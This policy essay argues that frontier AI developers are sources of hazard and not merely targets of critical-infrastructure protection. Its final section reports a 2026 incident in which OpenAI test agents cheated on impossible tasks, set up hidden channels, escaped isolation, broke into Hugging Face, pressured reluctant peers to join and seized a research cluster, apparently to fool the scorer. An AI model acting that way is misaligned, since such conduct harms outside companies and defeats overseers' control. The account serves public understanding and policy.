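# Frontier AI developers as sources of hazard rather than victims needing protection

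## How critical infrastructure protection treats private operators

Frontier AI developers design and train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, do research and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Governments are working out how to protect these companies and how to control them. One approach is to treat them, like power companies, banks and water utilities, as operators of critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously harm a country. Private firms own many of these systems, and the state helps the firms defend them.

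This approach arguably does not fit frontier AI developers. Critical infrastructure protection assumes that the operator is a target, so helping the operator also helps the public. With frontier AI developers, much of the danger comes from what they make and run, and it can reach outsiders without anyone attacking the company first. Cooperative protection may then reward the conduct that creates the danger, and letting developers write and police their own safety rules may amount to letting polluters regulate themselves. No single text makes the whole argument. Different writers hold its separate premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

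The argument depends on a contrast with the ordinary private operator, for whom the United States built its system of protection.

### What the law counts as critical

Congress defined critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in a provision now codified at 42 U.S.C. 5195c. The definition covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these. The test is the effect of losing the system or asset. A power station, for example, counts as critical because of what happens to other people when it stops working.

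The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the idea of critical infrastructure to the years between the world wars, when British and American theorists of strategic bombing looked for the industrial systems whose destruction would cripple an enemy's war economy. In the late 1990s, American officials looked for such systems in their own country. President Clinton's 1998 directive told agencies to work with private companies to remove vulnerabilities to physical and cyber attack, and President Bush's 2003 directive concerned "deliberate efforts to destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" infrastructure. Policy has since expanded to cover storms, accidents and worn-out equipment. Officials now emphasize resilience, such as keeping the electricity flowing when some equipment fails, as well as guarding particular sites. All of these policies treat the operator as the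 party to be protected from harm.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) makes a partial exception when it ranks individual assets, because it considers the deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and damage to national security that would follow from their disruption. A dam above a town can qualify on those criteria because of the water it would release, regardless of the power it supplies. But DHS still assumes that something would have to break the dam first.

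The definition has been hard to apply. The department's national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and its inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among the entries. A separate priority list, which Congress required in 2007, had 1,404 assets in May 2021. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates infrastructure protection, told government auditors that even this list was of little use.

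### An electric utility under attack

Suppose a private utility owns the substations, lines and control systems that serve a mid-sized city. Hackers working for a foreign government get into its control network, wait there for months, and cut the power during an international crisis. American officials already fear a similar attack. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, relays their warning that Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure serve espionage and also give China ways to disrupt services in a future crisis.

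When an attack cuts power, the utility loses revenue and pays for repairs. Its customers suffer far more. The hospital runs on backup generators, shops cannot open, and the water company's pumps stop. The utility may have defended itself badly, but someone else carried out the attack.

The government helps utilities in several ways. Intelligence agencies can observe foreign hackers in ways that power companies can't, and they pass on warnings. CISA provides free cybersecurity and physical security services. Officials meet privately with the industry to discuss threats, and federal law protects companies that share information about an attack.

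In return, the state mostly asks operators to participate. The Congressional Research Service observes that federal plans often depend on whether companies are willing and able to take part, invest in security, and report breaches quickly, even when reporting may damage their reputation or bring legal trouble. Operators may face large upfront costs. In electricity, federal regulators also enforce binding cybersecurity standards on the bulk power grid. Progress toward a general duty to report has been slow. Congress passed a law in 2022 to require operators to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments, and CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024. In early 2026, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* announced further public meetings on the rule's "scope and burden". The agency did not hold them as scheduled because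 its parent department had run out of funding, and the rule was still at the proposal stage in May, according to a later notice from CISA (2026).

### Sectors, lead agencies and shared warnings

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, chemicals, dams, communications and transportation. Each has a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency. For an electric utility, this is the Department of Energy. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, coordinates across all 16 sectors and leads some of them itself.

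Two kinds of council connect a sector to the government. A sector coordinating council brings together leading operators and trade associations, while a government coordinating council includes the federal, state and local agencies that oversee or assist them. The councils discuss threats and draw up recommendations. Information sharing and analysis centers handle day-to-day warnings by collecting reports of attacks and sharing them within an industry. Water utilities and hospitals each have such a center.

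An engineer at a utility may notice a login to the control system from an unfamiliar address. The company can then send technical traces of the intrusion, such as network addresses and samples of the malicious code, to its industry's information-sharing center and to CISA. Analysts compare them with other reports, recognize the intruder, and alert other utilities so they can search their own networks for the same traces. The reporting company gets help, but much of the benefit goes to companies that have not yet noticed intrusions into their own systems.

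A utility's lawyers might well advise it not to share information about threats, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 largely to change that advice. The Act lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and with one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). It limits their liability for doing so. It also exempts what they share from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand government records, and preserves legal privileges that sharing might otherwise waive, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The American Public Power Association (APPA), which represents publicly owned utilities, says the Act also provides protection under antitrust law, which competitors who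 regularly exchange information have reason to worry about.

The Congressional Research Service reports that assessments of partnership schemes are mixed. Some schemes drew little interest from industry, while others seem to have helped active communities grow.

### Why cooperation makes sense here, and where it falls short

The case for cooperation between government and private operators is that their interests mostly coincide. A utility earns money by delivering electricity, so an attack that causes a blackout costs it revenue and repairs, damages its standing with customers and regulators, and benefits nobody at the company. Cooperation also lets the utility's engineers, who understand their own equipment, share information with the government, which knows more about the attacker. If officials punished every weakness that a company disclosed, companies would disclose fewer, and the next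 company would be easier to attack. Private meetings and legal protection therefore seem reasonable in return for candor, at least where the company is only a target.

Even so, the utility's interest is smaller than the public's. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of an attack that would cost the utility $20 million and its customers $300 million, and a new security system would cut that chance to 5 percent for $3 million a year. The system would be worth $1 million a year to the utility (5 percent of $20 million), but $16 million a year to the utility and its customers together (5 percent of $320 million). A company that counted only its own losses would not buy the system, even though the total benefit is about five times the price.

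If a measure lowers the chance of an attack by *d*, the operator will pay for it only when it costs less than *d* times the operator's own loss. The public would want it whenever it costs less than *d* times everyone's loss. Economists call the difference between the two losses an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. The difference grows with the number of people who depend on the service and cannot recover their losses from the company. It also arises in supply chains, because an attack on a firm too small to meet the statutory definition can still spread to systems that meet it.

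For a similar reason, a company may disclose less about a breach than the public would like. It bears the embarrassment of disclosure, while other companies get much of the benefit.

These failures of the cooperative model justify some compulsion. But the utility already wants to keep the attacker out, even if it does too little, and free services, binding standards or permission to charge customers for security all get it to do more. A utility can also endanger people with no attacker involved, as when its power lines start a wildfire, but that is left to safety regulators and the courts rather than information-sharing councils.

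### The end of CIPAC and the arrival of ANCHOR-CI

For almost two decades the councils operated under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Its founding notice, the Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), gave its purpose as "an effective defense of our Nation's critical infrastructure." CIPAC mattered in practice because it was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires groups that advise the government to work in the open. According to a former CISA official in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, the exemption let companies and officials meet privately and at short notice, without announcing the meetings to the public. They could also choose members for their expertise without having to balance the interests represented, and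 they could skip the Act's public recordkeeping. The exemption did not shield records from the Freedom of Information Act, although many people believed that it did.

Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended CIPAC in March 2025. The administration gave little explanation beyond saying the framework was not flexible enough for modern threats. That same month, President Trump signed an order calling on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness. In response, the oil and gas sector stopped giving the federal government its cyber working group's findings, FDD reports, and representatives of several industries said their sectors no longer raised some sensitive subjects with officials.

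On July 1, 2026, under a new secretary, the department established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It runs for two-year terms, which the department can renew any number of times.

Sources disagree about whether the new framework, ANCHOR-CI, preserves CIPAC's legal protections. FDD says it does. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reported that CIPAC's liability protections are missing, and *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), from the water industry's warning center, WaterISAC, raised the same concern. The Federal Register notice does allow meetings to remain private. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the relevant passage: "the Secretary hereby exempts ANCHOR-CI from The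 Federal Advisory Committee Act."

The complaint about liability is less clear. Neither Smart Cities Dive nor WaterISAC names a provision of CIPAC that shielded companies from lawsuits, and everything on the former official's list follows from the advisory committee exemption. FDD also describes the old protections as exemptions of that kind. The two camps therefore seem to be using similar words for different things. Some of what industry misses may have been assurances in CIPAC's charter, since the new notice omits many of the charter's procedures, including rules on ethics and records. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, another former CISA official, writes that she expects those to appear in later bylaws. For companies that share threat data, the actual limits on liability are in the 2015 Act.

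That Act lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only through spending bills, first until January 30, 2026, and then until September 30 with no change of substance. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported a further extension to December 11, 2026, so the Act is still in force in early December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, chair of the committee responsible, who insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, a demand that has little to do with whether sharing works.

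ANCHOR-CI also changes who participates and who chooses them. Under CIPAC, each industry largely organized its own council and picked its own representatives. Now the director of CISA approves the members and can appoint more. Murray notes that supporters may see better accountability in this, while others may fear that the councils will lose the independence that made them useful for frank discussion. Sector councils continue, and the new framework adds regional councils, cross-sector councils for threats that affect several industries, and industry councils for businesses that fit no single sector. Murray lists data center operators and "advanced technology firms" among the businesses that did not fit neatly into the old scheme. CISA could now include a frontier AI developer alongside utilities and banks without anyone first designating AI as a seventeenth sector, a step some have proposed.

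## Target, conduit and source: three roles a developer can have

Utilities mostly harm the public when they stop working. AI companies would sometimes do the same, and placing OpenAI or Anthropic in a council beside utilities and banks makes most sense when that is the main danger. But an AI company can also do harm through what it makes or owns, and cooperative protection suits it less well as that second danger grows.

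These dangers can differ in whether the harm comes from losing the company's service or from the service itself, a product or some other property of the company. They can also differ in whether someone must attack the company before outsiders suffer.

A company is a target when an attacker or an accident could stop its service and harm the people who depend on it. It is a conduit when someone could steal or take over its property and use it to harm others. It is a source of hazard when its own products or operations could harm outsiders without anyone attacking it. Whether an attacker is involved matters mainly for telling a conduit from a source, since either a hacker or a storm can cut off a target's service.

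A customer who pays for an AI model and uses it to write malicious software has not attacked the developer, so on this test the developer is a source of the danger. The developer is not necessarily to blame, since the customer may be the only criminal involved and the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution.

Some cases are harder to place, such as when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. The user has in a sense taken over the model, but through an ordinary account, without breaking in. It seems best to count the developer as a source here too, because the weakness is in the product as sold, and the developer's choices about training and release affect how easily the trick works.

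### Six kinds of company

The power grid comes closest to being purely a target, though it has other roles too. Montgomery (2026) told the House of Representatives that hackers in the Chinese state-sponsored campaign Volt Typhoon have already infiltrated American energy grids. If they attacked, people would suffer because the power went off.

| Company | As a target | As a conduit | As a source of hazard |
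|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Homes and hospitals lose electricity | An intruder sends surges that wreck customers' equipment | A power line starts a wildfire |
| Dam | A town loses water and electricity | A saboteur opens the gates and floods the town | A neglected wall gives way |
| Bank | Customers cannot make payments | Thieves take over the payment system and drain accounts | The bank moves money for criminals |
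| Chemical plant | Waterworks run short of chlorine | A saboteur releases toxic gas | A worn valve leaks toxic gas |
| Software vendor | Customers lose a program they need | An attacker slips malicious code into an official update | A faulty update crashes customers' computers |
| AI developer | Businesses lose models they rely on | Thieves run a stolen model without its safeguards | The developer's AI agents break into other companies' systems |

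Banks fit less neatly than the table suggests. A bank that lends recklessly can collapse without being attacked, and its depositors then suffer partly from its conduct and partly from the loss of its service.

A near miss in July 2025 shows how a software vendor can become a conduit for an attack. An attacker exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers, and put malicious instructions into the official version, according to *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the nonprofit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The compromised version had 964,000 installations, and the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The attack endangered Amazon's customers but never took down its service.

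A single data center can be a target, a conduit and a source of hazard. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf, which were targets. It also warns that hackers could use a data center as a conduit by taking control of its workload and making its electricity use jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across the local grid. Some data centers have become sources of hazard, apparently without any attacker, because they have begun to disconnect unexpectedly from the grids of Texas and the eastern United States. Grid authorities have had to change how they plan for such large users as a result.

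Every company in the table has all three roles, so the test can only show which role accounts for most of the danger.

The legal definition of critical infrastructure is narrower, since it counts only harm from the "incapacity or destruction" of a system or asset. A model that helps a customer break into a hospital's network is still working, so the harm it does has no bearing on whether the developer's systems count as critical. A developer could therefore qualify because banks depend on its models, without anyone examining the damage those models do in normal operation.

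The narrow definition does not make designation a mistake. Dams and chemical plants can kill people in ways the definition ignores, but they are still on the list of 16 sectors, and separate safety rules deal with those dangers. The definition causes trouble only if officials treat designation as enough for a company that is also a source of hazard.

### The argument in four steps

The argument against relying on cooperative protection can now take a more exact form:

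1. Cooperative protection presupposes that the operator is mainly a target.
2. Frontier AI developers are, to a large extent, sources of hazard.
3. The interest of a source diverges from the public's interest in safety, and by more than the interest of a target does.
4. Cooperation alone will therefore yield too little safety from frontier AI developers.

The history of the policy and officials' current statements support the claim about cooperative protection. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was shifting its attention to the assets that adversaries are most likely to target and whose disruption would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. ClearanceJobs reported that Representative Andy Ogles, at a House hearing on data centers, spoke of a center being "attacked, disrupted, or taken offline." A critique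 from the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, calls the present framework "unfit for any AI regulatory task" because it already struggles to meet its nonregulatory goals.

The claim that developers are sources of hazard depends on evidence of what their models have done to outsiders and what the models can do in tests. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which prompted calls for new regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). No one has measured how much of the total danger comes from each role, but the argument doesn't depend on developers being only sources, since a company can be both a valuable target and a serious hazard.

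A utility has a financial interest in preventing blackouts because they cost it revenue, but harm from an AI model need not interrupt the developer's sales. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $300 million of harm to strangers, and a safeguard would halve that chance for $3 million. The safeguard would spare the public an expected $15 million of harm a year (5 percent of $300 million). If nobody could trace the harm to the model, the developer would gain nothing from the safeguard. If the safeguard also drove away customers, the developer would lose their business on top of the $3 million.

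Lawsuits, lost trust and employees' consciences can all make a developer bear some of the public's loss. The main dispute over this premise is how much of that loss they shift. The relevant evidence includes the damages courts can make developers pay, any expectation of government support, competitive pressure, and the histories of polluting industries and of industries that regulated themselves.

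Because the conclusion is about protection alone, someone could accept all of the premises and still favor threat briefings and free security services for AI companies, so long as binding rules came with them. Existing laws may already impose some such rules, and if they imposed enough, the conclusion would be true but matter little in practice. The record of voluntary arrangements is also relevant, because cooperation might improve safety more than one would expect from the economics.

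### The case for protecting developers as targets

Developers are real targets, and increasingly so as other industries come to rely on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. A failed AI control system at a utility could leave people without water or power, whereas a failed model at a bank might mean an unnecessary fraud alert. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when the system fails.

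Americans for Responsible Innovation makes one of the fullest cases for designation. Its August 2026 paper defines the AI sector as the organizations, facilities, technologies and industries whose primary purpose is developing, training, deploying and operating AI systems. Besides companies that design models, such as OpenAI and its competitors, the sector would include the data centers that run the models, the makers of specialized chips, the platforms that deliver AI to customers, and even power plants and communication lines built specially for AI data centers.

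The group then applies a test that CISA proposed after Congress, in the defense act for 2021, ordered a review of the list of sectors. A candidate sector must meet four conditions:

- Its assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would have debilitating effects on national security, the economy, public health or safety.
- Existing rules and governance do not adequately manage risks across the sector.
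- The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

Americans for Responsible Innovation relies largely on evidence of use for the condition about disruption. In a 2024 survey, 64 percent of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. Banks use AI to detect fraud, grid operators use it to predict when equipment will need maintenance, and the military has used it for targeting in Iran. These facts show that AI is widespread, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if it stopped. An office worker who loses a chatbot for a day may just work more slowly. The American Security Project offers stronger evidence. It counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, meaning uses in which the system's output is the primary basis for a decision with significant effects on citizens or national security.

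A hospital that loses one developer's model may also be able to switch to a competitor's, whereas a household has only one power line. But demand for AI computing exceeds supply, as the American Security Project points out, so competitors may not have capacity for a sudden influx of customers. Several models could also share a weakness and fail together, because a few companies build the underlying models from overlapping training data.

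That last worry does not belong entirely to the target case, and some of the best evidence for protecting AI companies is also evidence that they are sources. Models that share a flaw can fail together with no attacker involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites a 2026 survey in which 20 percent of organizations said AI-generated code had caused them serious security vulnerabilities. The group values Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, the paper's opening example, for finding thousands of software vulnerabilities and wants to protect it from foreign adversaries, but it also sees in Mythos how AI could help attackers exploit hospitals and utilities before they can patch their systems.

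On the condition about existing rules, the paper contrasts AI with two failed candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy. CISA had suggested considering both, but President Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure added neither. Officials explained that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no regulatory regime equal to its risks and that threats such as the theft of model weights have no parallel elsewhere.

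The reply answers the objection to the bioeconomy better than the one to space. The group's main reason for designating AI is that nearly every other sector now uses it, which is close to the reason officials gave for refusing space a sector of its own. A frontier AI developer might fit just as well in the existing information technology sector. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, thinks frontier models will eventually count as critical infrastructure but leaves open whether they will fall under a new sector or an existing one, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. He also expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead.

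The paper describes several kinds of threat. Attackers can corrupt the data a model learns from or hide instructions in the text it reads. They can steal a model's weights or copy its abilities through its answers. Hostile states can restrict the minerals chipmakers need, or ship impure materials that ruin chips in production. Spies can infer secrets such as encryption keys from a data center's sounds and power use. The paper also describes indirect attacks through the power supply. Large transformers can take months or years to replace, and most AI data centers have only short-term backup power.

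On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers able to run AI. In the United States, opponents of AI have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centers. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone who works inside a data center.

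These attacks support protecting data centers more directly than protecting AI developers. Amazon's facilities serve many customers with no connection to frontier models, and developers often do not own the buildings where their models run. The American Security Project accordingly asks only for AI data centers to become the seventeenth sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include developers too, as would the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. CSIS argues that developers working with the national laboratories on nuclear and other defense research could give foreign hackers an easier route to sensitive information.

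### What designation would bring

Designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence suited to their systems, according to CyberScoop. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to order it in a national security memorandum. A lead agency would then coordinate with industry, identify the most important companies and share intelligence about threats. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the paper, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense as the lead because it already works across sectors. The lead agency could also speed up construction by coordinating financing, faster permits and emergency powers over supply chains.

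The proposal goes beyond voluntary help by requiring AI companies to report incidents under the 2022 reporting law, once CISA finishes the rule that puts it into effect. The group also wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force to audit data centers and work with companies on enforceable security standards, and it wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund better security technology. Its press release, *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, stresses that voluntary corporate measures should not be the only protection.

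So the numbered argument does not refute this proposal, which includes some compulsion. But most of the compulsion concerns security against outsiders: who can enter the building, who can get into the network, and which staff the company can trust. A developer could meet every such standard and still release a model that helps criminals. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions safety in its request for research money and wants officials to classify AI systems partly by their effect on human health and safety. But its central recommendations are about defending the developer.

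Others doubt designation would achieve even that. Jacob Krell, of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs, told ClearanceJobs that Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it." Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually, but told CyberScoop that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

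There is also a political objection to designation. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI industry groups have lobbied for it for months. Boguslaw's sources said the status would largely serve to increase surveillance of people who criticize AI. They are predicting how officials would use it, and the explosives at data centers show that some of the threat from opponents is real. But a council that shares information about threats to a company will eventually have to decide whether a protest counts as a threat.

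### Stolen weights

A trained AI model consists of a set of learned numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Developing a leading model costs billions of dollars, so its weights are valuable to competitors and foreign governments. CSIS considers unreleased weights an especially attractive target, since a country that lags in computing power could use stolen ones to speed up its own work.

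Theft of a model harms the developer and also makes it a conduit for harm to others. While a model stays on the company's own computers, the company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and cut off a customer who misuses it. A thief who runs the model elsewhere escapes this monitoring and can train the model further so that it stops refusing. The people the thief then attacks may never have dealt with the developer.

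Present defenses do not seem strong enough to prevent this. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), summarizing a *Financial Times* report of December 4, reports that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. The ratings come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The reviews also identified what *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) calls a possible exposure to "catastrophic misuse."

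Even a skeptic of cooperative protection has reason to support some of it to prevent weight theft. When an intelligence agency warns a developer about an intruder, the warning protects both the company's investment and anyone the thief would have harmed with the model. Protecting a utility's control network similarly serves both the company and the public.

The developer's losses and other people's losses also differ in size, as they do with the utility. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the same reviews, notes that stronger security may cost the companies a lot. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security, which is an argument for binding security standards as well as free help.

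Even perfect security would not stop a model from causing harm while under its owner's control. The developer also decides how dangerous the models it stores are, just as an explosives manufacturer decides how much to keep in the warehouse. And if a company chooses to publish a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the company's monitoring. The company is then a source of the hazard, although the harm to outsiders may be the same as if the weights had been stolen.

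### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In a process called distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers.

In a warning issued on September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns against American AI developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The models they copied from included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel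 agencies warn* (2026).

Anthropic had earlier accused three of the companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. In April 2026 the White House had also told federal agencies to share information with AI companies about such campaigns and help them respond, an example of the cooperative model with the developer as the injured party.

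Distillation is harder to classify than theft because nobody breaks in and the method is ordinary. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and that academics often distill companies' models for research. The Chinese campaigns differ from these uses because they used false accounts and did not have permission.

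Unauthorized copying mainly hurts the developer, whose competitors get some of its work cheaply. It also puts outsiders at risk if the copies are more dangerous than the original. Anthropic argues that they are, because a model built this way is unlikely to keep the original's safety guardrails. That is plausible, since a copyist can choose which answers to train on and has little reason to collect refusals. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and how much a missing guardrail matters depends on the abilities the copy acquires.

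Michael Kratsios, the White House official behind the April memo, raised a somewhat different concern, warning that copying can remove guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking," according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A politically slanted chatbot is much less dangerous than one that helps with a cyberattack. The public therefore has less stake in preventing distillation than in preventing weight theft. Officials who treat both simply as Chinese theft of American technology may put public effort into preventing what is mostly a commercial loss.

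### Ortega's "security-critical" sectors

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) starts from what AI could do to the country, whereas the proposals for designation start from what the country would lose if AI stopped working. Ortega, of the AI safety lab Apollo Research, coined the term "security-critical" for sectors that pose extreme risks to national security. Ortega puts frontier AI development in this category alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation, and biological research that could also be used to cause harm.

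In Ortega's account, they all have a worst case of at least thousands of deaths in a short time. They differ, however, on the two questions about harm and attackers. The Chernobyl accident, the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife and the 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet laboratory all killed people without an attack on the operator, so the operators were sources. On September 11, 2001, hijackers took over aircraft and used them to kill about 3,000 people, which made the airlines conduits. The harm in these cases was not the loss of electricity, flights or research. "Security-critical" thus covers both ways a company's property can hurt outsiders, as a source or as a conduit, but leaves out the loss of service that defines critical infrastructure.

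The worst-case standard rests more on estimates than on past accidents. Tenerife killed 583 people and the anthrax leak 68, well short of thousands. For nuclear power, Ortega relies on a 1975 government estimate of up to 3,000 early deaths, and for biological research, on a paper's hypothetical scenario in which an escaped pathogen kills tens of millions. The case for including AI was also a forecast. Ortega wrote that the models available to the public in March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger, but noted that OpenAI's ratings of its own models for cyber risk and for chemical, biological and nuclear risk had risen from low to medium within about seven months. By August 2026 CyberScoop was reporting that frontier models were escaping their test environments and hacking live systems, though no disaster on the scale of thousands of deaths had followed.

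Because Ortega sees developers as sources of hazard, Ortega's plan would require them to make a reasoned case, with evidence, that a frontier model does not pose a national security risk before they release it. A developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened that case. The agency could then examine the model, investigate the cause, and require every relevant developer to improve its safety and security. Sharing information under the 2015 Act is voluntary, but Ortega's plan would make reporting a duty because of the danger the product poses. A developer would have to report a flaw in its own model even if no attacker had found it.

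The two categories are compatible. Nuclear reactors are among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and nuclear power is also on Ortega's list. An AI developer could likewise receive warnings about foreign hackers from one agency and answer to another for what its models do. However, Ortega's plan applies to models after their public release, so it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI was still testing internally. Ortega acknowledges that developers could, in principle, write the same kind of safety case for models they use only internally.

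## Evidence that developers create danger for others

A frontier AI developer can endanger outsiders in two ways even when no one has attacked it. Its own operations can go wrong, as when agents in a test break into another company's computers. It can also supply a model that customers or criminals use to do harm. Developers documented several incidents of harm from their own operations in 2026, though the damage was limited. Misuse could do much more damage, but it is harder to estimate how much any one developer adds to that danger.

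### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives a model a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. Developers run such tests to learn what a model can do and what safeguards it will need, so OpenAI had left off many of the protections its public products have. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task on their own. OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

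Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves during the incident. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and found ways to leave one another messages and access the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

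On July 10, one agent found working login credentials for the model-sharing platform Hugging Face exposed online. By the next day, agents were running commands on the company's servers. Over the weekend they spread through its internal systems and collected more credentials, until Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do any of this.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. OpenAI's alarms did not prompt an investigation until July 19, the same day the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and disclosed its part the next day.

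The intrusion went deep but did relatively little damage. Hugging Face's later timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions by the attackers. They reached only five datasets of customer content, whose names suggest a connection with the tests, and read only customer records concerning search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data, but it still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and work with outside forensic specialists. OpenAI reported that the agents had also taken over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack.

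### What OpenAI and METR found

OpenAI let two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at the company examining part of the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the unauthorized message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part.

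Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. OpenAI found that some refused, and that a few tried to stop others from moving private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to.

The accounts differ somewhat on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also named the search for solutions online as a main cause. METR concluded that most agents cared more about how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to reject such answers, so they looked for data on Hugging Face that would help them get past it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so breaking into another company did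 not improve the agents' scores.

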